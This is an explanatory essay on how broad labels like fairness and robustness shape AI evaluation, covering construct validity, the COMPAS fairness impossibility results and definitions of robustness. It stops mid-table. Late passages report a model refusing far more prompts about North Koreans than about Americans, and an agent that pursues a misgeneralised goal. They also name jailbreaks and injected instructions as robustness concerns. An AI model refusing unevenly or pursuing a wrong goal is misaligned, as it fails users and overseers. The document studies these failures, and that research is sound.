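# How umbrella terms like robustness and trustworthiness steer what AI safety research measures

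## Umbrella terms, constructs and benchmarks

AI safety researchers group their work under a few broad words, chiefly fairness, robustness, reliability, trustworthiness and safety. Each word names a quality that people want in an AI system and covers several failure types, or specific ways a system can go wrong. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has a safety problem, and so, in a different sense, does one so cautious that it refuses to explain how to kill weeds. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Researchers mostly compare systems by their scores on standard tests, and they usually report those scores under one of the broad words.

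Two image-recognition models can both be called robust yet do well on different kinds of altered pictures. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared versions of ResNet-50, a standard program for naming the object in a photograph. They had trained one version on pictures with added noise, which a second network designed to be as confusing as possible. Another team had trained a different version on adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes computed to push the program toward a wrong answer. The noise-trained version named 47% of out-of-focus pictures correctly, and the attack-trained version 21.4%. Under deliberate attack, the noise-trained version scored 28.6% and the attack-trained version 58.5%. The attack-trained version is also weaker on clean pictures (60.5% against about 76%), which explains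 part of the gap on blur but not all of it. An ordinary ResNet-50 with neither kind of training scored 38.7% on the out-of-focus pictures, higher than the attack-trained version.

The exact pattern depends on the set-up. On the much smaller pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that attack training worked better than noise training on every kind of blur. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that models tuned on blurred pictures gained little or nothing on noisy ones, and vice versa. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) surveyed 326 image models in *Beyond Accuracy* and recorded three robustness figures rather than one, covering attacks, corrupted pictures and unfamiliar kinds of picture such as sketches. Larger training sets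 improved nearly everything they measured, but lowered resistance to attack in Transformers, one of the two main families of image model.

The word "robust" may also suggest that a model sees roughly as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial pictures built to make pairs of attack-trained classifiers disagree. Seventeen attack-trained classifiers that were not used to make the pictures matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

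### What an umbrella term does

The sociologists of science Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, proposed the name "umbrella term" for a label that links various research areas to one another and connects them as a whole to a public concern. One of their examples is "ageing research", which groups projects by their relevance to an ageing society, whereas an older disciplinary name such as "biogerontology" would have indicated a method and a subject. The drawback, which Rip and Voß call black-boxing, is that people can refer to a tangle of separate issues without examining them.

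In Rip and Voß's account, an umbrella term brings resources to a field, because its broad promise gives funders a reason to pay for work whose uses are still uncertain. It also puts the field under pressure to be relevant, because funders later ask about the promise they paid for. Rip and Voß describe the process as a meeting of supply and demand. Scientists package proposals in terms they expect policy makers to recognise, and policy makers look for fields they can connect to a public interest. When both sides settle on the same term, institutes, journals and funding programmes form around it, people begin to argue over who belongs under it, and what began as a fragile proposal becomes hard to dislodge.

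Rip and Voß were writing about the names of research fields. "Robustness" and "fairness" fit their definition of an umbrella term a little awkwardly because, unlike "ageing research", each also names a quality. They noticed a similar double meaning in "sustainability". They held that sustainability was not yet an umbrella term in the strict sense, because no fixed bundle of research went by that name, though the word already had a diffuse positive force that made people want to claim it. In AI, "robustness" both names a body of research with its own leaderboards and describes a quality that buyers would like a product to have. People ask how robust or how safe a model is, and they would like a number in reply.

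### From a word to a score

Social scientists have long turned such words into numbers, and they call the abstract quality behind a score a construct. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), where they observed that even simple measurements rest on assumptions. To measure height, someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the right measure for a wheelchair user. Socio-economic status is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. An analyst has to infer it from signs such as income, wealth, education and occupation, and choose a rule for combining them. If the analyst uses income alone, a wealthy artist who earns little ranks near the bottom.

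In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide the process of measuring a concept into four levels adapted from political science. Their worked example is measuring how much text demeaning to social groups a chatbot produces.

The first level is a loose concept, which covers everything anyone might mean by demeaning text about any group. The second level is a precise definition. The investigator picks particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and observable signs, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The investigator also decides how to combine the signs, in this case by adding them up. The third level is the instrument, which consists of the annotators, their written guidelines on what to count, and the procedure for adding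 up their counts. The fourth level is the score, which comes from applying the instrument to a sample of the chatbot's replies. A reply that twice likens a group to an animal and once to a disease would score 3.

Each step leaves something out, and it matters which step does. A reader might object that the list of signs omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". That objection concerns the definition, and a person with no technical training can make it. If a bug leaves one of the patterns out of the sum, the definition may be fine, but the instrument doesn't implement it. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the two levels separate partly because people affected by a system can join an argument about definitions far more easily than one about code.

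They observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, both start from a high-level definition of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers to supply and judge examples. The definition leaves unclear whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so each crowdworker had to decide individually, and those decisions became part of the data.

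Such tests are benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models on common terms. For the chatbot, a benchmark would consist of a fixed set of prompts and the rule for counting demeaning patterns in the replies. Anyone can run it without reading the definition of the concept it is meant to measure, if there is one. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), found that more than half rested on a contested definition of the concept or on none at all. A little under half came with no reported argument or evidence that the test measured what its designers said it did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds, from the same review, that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing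 results.

The two versions of ResNet-50 also went through these levels. Both began from the loose idea that a classifier should keep working when its input changes. One definition of robustness is how often the classifier is right when pictures are degraded by noise, blur, bad weather or compression. The other is how often it is right under the most damaging change an attacker can find within a small limit. Each definition has its own instrument and yields its own number, and both numbers are valid. Reporting either one as "robustness" without its definition causes confusion.

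### Whether the score fits the construct

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct that people say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, and that a case for it rests on several kinds of evidence, from whether the scores look plausible to what happens once people act on them. Validity differs from reliability, which in the statistical sense means only that repeated measurements give the same result. A benchmark can return the same score every time and still fail to measure much of what its title refers to.

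A case from American health care, which Jacobs and Wallach take from Obermeyer and colleagues, shows the harm that a poor fit between a concept and its measure can do. Hospitals used computer models to choose patients for programmes that offered extra care. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the models predicted costs, because costs were on record. Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had had less access to care. In the one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Even perfect predictions of cost would not have fixed the problem, because the fault lay in using cost to measure need.

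The two kinds of evidence that bear most directly on umbrella terms are convergence, which means that tests of one construct give similar results, and discrimination, which means that those results match the results of tests of other constructs less closely. To check convergence for the chatbot, an investigator could train a classifier to find the same demeaning patterns and compare its counts with those of the human annotators. If the counts disagree, at least one instrument is faulty. To check discrimination, the investigator could compare the demeaning-text scores with scores for plain hostility. Some overlap is natural because demeaning text is often hostile, but if the scores were nearly identical, the demeaning-text test would probably be measuring hostility of any kind, including hostility toward nobody in particular.

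In the social sciences, a new test normally has to agree with an older, validated one. AI has few such older tests, perhaps none. Desai and colleagues therefore group benchmarks by the concept their designers said they were measuring, run the same models on all of them, and check whether benchmarks in the same group rank the models alike. They acknowledge that poor agreement is hard to interpret. When two benchmarks disagree, one may be bad, or both may be good and their designers may have meant different things by "bias" or "refusal".

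Early in the twentieth century, educational psychologists coined the terms "jingle fallacy", for treating two things as the same because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy", for treating one thing as two because it has two names. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which describes a search tool for benchmark questions, lists under "solving puzzles" both a request for help with a first crossword and a question about the colours of objects in a row, one of which is a purple puzzle. Counting success on both as evidence of puzzle-solving ability would be an example of the jingle fallacy, because it would rely only on the word "puzzle".

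*BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two tests of general ability. Such a high correlation suggests a possible jangle, where one construct goes by two names, but doesn't prove it. Two distinct abilities can rise together because both improve as models grow, much as height and vocabulary rise together in children.

### A single trait or an index of parts

It is fair to expect convergence only if a score is supposed to reflect one underlying thing, and many sound measures are not meant to do that. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference between these two kinds of measure in medicine.

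In a trait model, also called a reflective model, the construct causes the signs. For example, melancholia causes low mood, tiredness and poor sleep. Each sign is yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, where η is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the trait shows in that sign, and εᵢ is error. Because η appears in every equation, the signs have to move together. If all the variables are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two signs is λ₁λ₂, so two signs that each have a λ of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. The signs are also interchangeable, so a doctor who drops one loses some precision but still measures melancholia.

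In an index, or formative model, the parts instead make up the construct: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ, where each x is a part, each γ is its weight, and ζ is whatever the list leaves out. Job loss, divorce and a death in the family all add to life stress, but there is no reason to expect a person who suffers one to suffer the others. The parts may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, and removing one changes what the index means.

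The Apgar score for newborns is a familiar index. Shortly after birth, a doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour) and adds them up. Several signs tend to fall together in a baby badly short of oxygen, but the score would still be useful if the five were unrelated, because each is worth a doctor's attention and a low total calls for help in any case. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* goes further and treats high correlation between the parts of an index as a defect, since the parts then repeat one another. On this view, one should judge an index by how openly and fully it covers its subject and how well it agrees with outside evidence.

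Low correlation among tests that share a label discredits the label only if people use it as the name of a trait. If they use it as the name of an index, the tests need not correlate, but someone has to specify the parts and how much each one counts. The choice also affects what one test result shows about the others. If robustness were a trait, a good score under attack would be some evidence of good performance on blurred inputs, just as tiredness is some evidence of low mood. If it is an index, the score under attack provides no such evidence, and a claim about overall robustness requires measuring the other parts too. People may think in terms of traits by default. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development*, which examines scores for drug withdrawal in newborns, reports that people often assume the trait model when they judge a clinical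 tool.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that umbrella terms steer AI safety research can now take a more exact form. It has four premises.

1. The label covers failure types that do not rise and fall together.
2. People treat the label as the name of one thing.
3. Credit and money attach to the label.
4. So work gathers on the part that is easiest to measure, and people claim progress for the whole.

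The argument depends on all three premises. If reducing one failure under a label also reduced the others, it would make sense to work on the easiest one. If people read the label as a list of separate parts, they would ask which part a result concerned and would not mistake a narrow result for a broad one. If funders and reviewers rewarded work on particular failure types, the broad term would have little influence on what researchers measure.

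Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence. Whether failures move together can be measured in two ways, which can give different answers. One is to compare many existing models and see whether those that do well on one test also do well on another. The other is to change a single model, as with the noise-trained and attack-trained versions of ResNet-50, and see what else changes. Large models tend to beat small ones at most things, so failures can look closely linked across models even if reducing one failure in any single model increases another. *BenchScope* reports pairs of benchmarks whose scores are negatively correlated after controlling for model size.

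Finding out how people read a label requires looking at what they write and decide. People can notice when a label makes a varied field look uniform. Rip and Voß recount that the European Commission started writing "nanotechnologies" in the plural because the singular had this effect.

The step to the fourth premise is causal and the hardest to establish. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes companies going to great lengths for good scores and benchmarks influencing how developers train and adjust their models. This is evidence that scores attract effort, whatever umbrella term they fall under. Researchers in fields with no umbrella term also favour what they can measure easily, so we would expect work to concentrate there even if the label had no influence.

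## Fairness as a name for conflicting criteria

Researchers usually need experiments to learn whether the failures grouped under a label rise and fall together, but for fairness a theorem gives part of the answer. It shows that several definitions of a fair prediction cannot all be met at once, except in two special cases. A researcher on educational testing proved an early version in 1971, and computer scientists proved another in 2016, during a public dispute over a program that scores criminal defendants.

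### Fair tests in the 1960s and 1970s

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics, people soon asked whether colleges' and employers' tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. In 1966 Anne Cleary, who worked for a test maker, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She called a test biased if a single formula for predicting all applicants' college grades from their scores was consistently too high or too low for some group. The test looks unfair to that group if the predictions are too low. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to earn.

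Critics objected that Cleary's definition ignored how mistakes affect groups with different success rates. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same for each group. If half of one group and a third of another would do the job well, an employer could fairly hire half of the first and a third of the second. Thorndike saw that this would always conflict with judging each applicant by a predicted score.

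In the same year Richard Darlington restated the rival definitions as correlations, which made them comparable. Suppose that group membership correlates 0.2 with later grades and test scores correlate 0.5 with grades. Each definition then requires a different correlation between scores and group membership for the test to be fair. Cleary's definition gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 (for normally distributed variables), and Thorndike's gives 0.2. A third definition, under which group membership may affect scores only through ability, gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A fourth, which Darlington mentioned only briefly, gives zero. A test that satisfies one of these definitions therefore fails the other three. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts grades perfectly or group membership has no correlation with grades.

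In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed another definition, that among people who would succeed, the same share of each group should be selected. Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, the rule that among people selected, the same share of each group should succeed. By March 1976 the subject filled an entire issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. Work on formal definitions then nearly stopped, which Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute partly to the lack of clarity about when to prefer one competing definition to another. Several researchers had concluded that each definition expressed a set of values and that statistics could not be used to choose among them. In 2001 Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

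A narrower line of work survived. Test designers still use differential item functioning, which checks whether people of equal ability from different groups have the same chance of answering a given test question correctly. Because the check concerns one kind of failure, a designer who finds a suspect question can look for the cause and perhaps drop the question without first settling what fairness is.

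### The COMPAS dispute

The argument returned in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had scored 5 or more, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white defendants had scored below 5. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

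Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected that conclusion. Its *Response to ProPublica* defends the program on two other measures, accuracy equity and predictive parity. Accuracy equity means that the scores rank people about equally well within each race, and on ProPublica's figures they did. Predictive parity means that about the same share of flagged people reoffend in each race. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

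Both sides could be right because they divided by different totals. ProPublica divided the number of people wrongly flagged by the number who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided the number rightly flagged by the total number flagged. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the first figure, and a judge interpreting a score has reason to care about the second. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar, analyses the dispute as a contest over which error and which measure of accuracy to choose.

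Two criticisms of ProPublica's method do not remove the conflict between the two measures. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had merged medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the gap was wider when only high scores were counted, with black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to get a high score. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important error in how ProPublica had prepared its two-year data, so the reoffending rates in those data may be wrong.

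The criteria in dispute, and one that neither side relied on, all compare two groups. "Flagged" here means that the program predicts reoffending.

| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups | Counterpart in test fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | At each score, the share who reoffend | Cleary (1966), for normally distributed variables |
| Predictive parity | Among people flagged, the share who reoffend | Linn (1973) |
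| Equal false positive rates | Among people who do not reoffend, the share flagged | Petersen and Novick (1976) |
| Equal false negative rates | Among people who reoffend, the share not flagged | Cole (1973) |
| Demographic parity | The share of everyone flagged | Darlington's fourth definition (1971), roughly |

Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity because people above the cut-off may have a higher average score in one group than in the other.

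### Why the criteria conflict

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that the gap in false positives followed from arithmetic. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who reoffend, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

Of the N people, Np reoffend, and the program catches a share 1 − FNR of them. It therefore makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

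FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a program has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates of reoffending, its false positive rate must differ between them. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, and that each group has 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 300 of them. Since PPV is 0.6, it flags 500 people in total, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the program flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in total, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.17.

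The program could equalise the false positive rates and keep PPV at 0.6, but the false negative rates would then differ. With a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups, the false negative rate would have to be 0.70 in the first group and 0.30 in the second.

The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting each group's figures into the identity gives the published false positive rates of 45% and 23%. If white defendants had reoffended at the black defendants' rate but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would have been 38%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the difference in base rates, and most of the rest comes from COMPAS missing a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

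ProPublica denied that it had neglected base rates. It argued, among other things, that a flag multiplied the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants and only 1.61 for black defendants, a measure calculated without the base rate. But rearranging the identity shows that when PPV is equal, this multiplier, (1 − FNR)/FPR, must be lower in the group with the higher base rate. The difference is therefore another consequence of predictive parity and is not separate evidence of bias.

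Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores with no cut-off. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The average score of people who do not reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do. All three conditions can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

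A few lines of algebra show why. Within a group, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a program can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the shared base rate as their score.

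These are the two exceptions that Darlington found in 1971. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as programs. Fairness is an unusual umbrella term because no method short of perfect prediction can satisfy all its criteria when base rates differ. By contrast, a new training method might one day make image classifiers better at both blurred pictures and pictures altered to fool them. Anyone who combines the fairness criteria into one score has to decide, by setting the weights, which group will bear the errors.

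### What the proof changed

After these results, a paper that called a program fair had reason to say in which sense. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), about a program that predicts whether returning a child to its family will succeed, is a careful example. It adopts equal error rates, cites the impossibility theorems to explain why the program cannot also be calibrated, and defends the choice by appealing to the values of people with a stake in the system. It also names the rival criterion the researchers would adopt if given convincing reasons.

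*Beyond Impossibility* (2022) examined how later papers cited the theorem and found that several used it to promote their own approaches. One recommended counterfactual fairness as a way to bypass the theorem. Under this criterion, a person would get the same decision if they had belonged to the other group.

The field kept the name "fairness." Hutchinson and Mitchell presented their history at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and data on Broward County's defendants became a common test set for definitions of fairness. News coverage did not always name the criterion. ProPublica reported the new proofs under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The proofs show that at least one criterion must fail, and calling that failure "bias" assumes that bias means unequal error rates.

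Researchers have kept adding fairness criteria and proving theorems about which ones conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares two groups in one respect, so a model can pass them all while the groups differ in some respect that the list leaves out. A checklist dense enough to close every gap brings back the classical impossibility results. Approximate fairness remains possible, with some loss of predictive power.

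### Objections to the impossibility results

One objection is that the theorem turns a social question into a choice of statistic. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) attributes the difficulty to examining a single decision in isolation. It proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which also considers the inequalities behind the data and the consequences of the decision. For bail, this means asking why base rates differ and whether a high score should lead to jail at all. The first question matters because the base rates in the COMPAS data are rates of arrest, which depend on policing as well as crime.

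Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. She notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets support, so a false positive there means unneeded help instead of a harsher penalty. The same imbalance in false positives between groups can therefore be a harm in one court and close to a benefit in another. The criteria still conflict mathematically for any institution that sorts people by predicted risk. But how the institution uses the scores can change how much people lose from errors, which the formal criteria do not measure.

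A second objection is that the conflict can be small in practice. If the base rates in the worked example were 0.40 and 0.42, the false positive rates would be about 0.27 and 0.29, a gap few people would object to. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their three conditions can all nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise finds that the impossibility "degrades smoothly" as the constraints loosen. *Beyond Impossibility* takes this as a reason to balance the criteria instead of abandoning one of them. The room for balancing them depends on the case, and there isn't much when the base rates are 51% and 39% and the program is as inaccurate as COMPAS.

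Fairness criteria can also differ between the score and the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibrated scores and equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them, and shows that the two requirements are compatible. The identity still applies to the decisions, however. If both groups have a false positive rate of 0.20 and a false negative rate of 0.40, then with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, 75% of flags are correct in the first group and 56% in the second. An objection like Northpointe's would apply to such a program.

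### Fairness in language models

All of this concerns programs that predict an outcome someone can later check, which a chatbot that drafts emails or answers questions about history mostly doesn't do. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual fairness metrics for language models measure associations, such as whether naming a religion makes a completion more violent or whether a user's gender changes the advice. A model with no such differences would meet something like demographic parity, which researchers rarely consider enough to make a system fair.

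Anthis and colleagues also argue that the formal criteria do not carry over to a general-purpose model. Error rates and base rates are defined for a particular population and task, and such a model has no fixed version of either. Removing information about gender might suit a lending decision but would make medical advice worse, since pregnancy can matter there. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that new criteria may avoid the problem.

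Recent papers define fairness in quite different ways. *Bias Ahead* (2026) defines it as the absence of prejudice, while *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for whether a model reacts equally to different users or groups. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) gives a more testable definition, based on whether the claims made in long answers vary more between groups than within them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) offers a formula for two groups but calls it "just one possible definition". *Fair Like Us?* (2026) applies the word to the division of goods rather than to demographic groups. It tests whether models accept a division in which, for example, nobody would prefer another person's share. Models were stricter than people, who accepted an approximately fair share about half the time.

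Two fairness measures can give conflicting results on the same set of answers. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about people of different race and socio-economic status, where the text gave too little information to answer. Most models correctly chose "unknown". One measure was near zero for every model, indicating hardly any disparity, while the other was infinite for all but one. The second measure uses ratios, so it becomes infinite when a favourable answer is very rare for one group and absent for another, even though the difference between the groups is tiny. According to the paper, the field has no accepted threshold for calling a model unfair.

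The habit of naming a fairness criterion has only partly carried over to language models. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. But some questions call for distinguishing between groups. For example, US law lets a synagogue restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates, and the American draft applies to men but not to women. More than half of the benchmarks also left unclear whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

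Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions. Half require the model to treat two groups differently, and half require it to treat them alike. The first score is the share of "different" questions the model gets right. The second falls when the model draws distinctions on the "alike" questions. In late 2024, two models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on existing benchmarks, including the bias test BBQ, but rarely passed 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to be unbiased lowered the first score in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny that either sex was. Instructions to notice differences raised the first score but lowered the second, so here too fairness covers two conflicting aims.

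The first reason Wang and colleagues give for so many benchmarks settling on identical treatment is convenience. A researcher can swap one group's name for another's and check whether the output changes, at scale and without studying any context. This explanation fits the claim that research concentrates on whatever part of a label is easiest to measure, though it is expert judgement rather than a test of cause. Wang and colleagues also mention recent American legal trends toward treating everyone identically, which would encourage the same choice whatever the benchmarks were called.

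Some researchers now use narrower categories than bias. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) lists stereotyping, toxicity, exclusion, unequal performance and unequal allocation among the things "bias" covers, and says that an evaluation has to match how the system is used. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) focuses on erasure, the harm of making a group's language or experiences invisible. It identifies whose absence would count as erasure in earlier papers, where in a model those papers looked for it, and what the alternative would have been.

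An unspecified measure can also miss unequal treatment entirely. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to one. Llama 3.1 refused to answer 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Auditors commonly discard refusals before scoring, which removes this disparity from the results. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran seven bias tests, but none identified the problem. On several, North Koreans appeared to be treated less badly than before, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. One word list appeared to register the gap, but only because it included "can", which its software found in "I can't". The other two models never refused, so the size of the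 effect may not generalise, but a test that scores one reply at a time will miss a difference in refusal rates whichever model is tested. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing refusal rates for each group alongside the bias scores of the answers.

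## Robustness to noise, attack and changed conditions

Every use of the word "robustness" means that something keeps working when conditions change, but fields differ on what has to keep working and which conditions change. Two definitions of fairness can conflict mathematically, whatever program produces the scores, but conflicts between kinds of robustness can rarely be proved so generally. Whether a model can have two kinds at once depends on the data and on how it is trained. Researchers have proved that some kinds exclude each other in a simple artificial problem, and they have measured milder conflicts in real image classifiers.

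### How the word spread

The technical term seems to have started in statistics. Kafadar, in *John Tukey and Robustness*, tentatively traces it to a 1953 article by George Box. Many statistical tests assume that errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and Box looked at what happens when they don't. According to the summary in Box's *This Week's Citation Classic*, tests that compare averages are far more robust than tests that compare variances (how widely values spread), so a departure from normality that barely affects a test of averages could spoil a test of variances.

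Statisticians then began designing methods to be robust. A trimmed mean, for example, discards the largest and smallest values before averaging, so one mistyped income cannot distort it much. *Robust statistics*, a web page about P. J. Huber's book of the same name, lists three things Huber wanted from such a method: it should work nearly as well as possible when its assumptions hold, get only slightly worse when they are slightly wrong, and avoid catastrophe when they are somewhat further off.

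Engineers apply the word to whole systems. A standard glossary from the IEEE, an engineers' association, defines robustness as the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful surroundings. A booking form that rejects 31 February instead of crashing is robust in this sense. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, quote the glossary and adapt it into a formula. E(S) is the probability that a system S gives the right answer, and δ(S) is the same system after some disturbance to its data, its program or the software it runs on. The measure of robustness is then

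r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% has an r of 20 points, and a smaller r is better. This adaptation slightly changes the meaning of robustness. The booking form does well by rejecting invalid input, but a foggy photograph is valid input, and the classifier should still name the object in it.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, and for many machine-learning researchers robustness came to mean resistance to them. Others used the word for performance on pictures with ordinary defects such as noise and blur, or for performance under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. During development, one program graded photographs of the eye as well as specialists did, but it could not grade many of the photographs that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. Tocchetti, Corti and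 colleagues (2022) reviewed several hundred papers in *A.I. Robustness* and called the notion "ill-defined". They report a general definition under which a model's performance should be insensitive to errors in its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. But research in the two main branches they describe, on attacks and on natural disturbances, mostly alters the inputs rather than the parameters.

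Language models brought further meanings of robustness, each requiring a different behaviour. A model should give the same answer when a user rewords a question, and *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) treats synonymous prompts as the counterpart of similar pictures. A model should also keep refusing when it is given a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round its training to refuse certain requests. And it should carry on with the user's task when it meets an injected instruction, which someone else has planted in a web page or email that the model reads while doing that task.

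Researchers have also used "robustness" to cover a system's aims. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation as "a specific form of robustness failure", in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide through a simulated landscape. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

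Both are failures under changed conditions, but Shah and colleagues count only the wrong order as goal misgeneralisation, because in that case the agent kept its skills. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this task, while the agent that followed the bad guide scored well below zero because it used robust skills to pursue a goal that was not robust.

A harmless version of the problem can occur in language models. Shah and colleagues gave a model ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities whose values it had to request. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer.

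### What stays stable, and under which changes

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, observe that the word does not appear in the index of three influential machine-learning textbooks. Their remedy is to require four details from anyone who uses it. The target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every setting m in the domain,

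distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ tolerance

The condition covers every setting in the domain, so one bad case violates it, however rare. Four of the meanings above could be specified as follows.

| Meaning | Target | Modifier | Example of a domain | Example of a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | Share of pictures named correctly | Picture quality | Blur up to a stated strength | A loss of 10 points |
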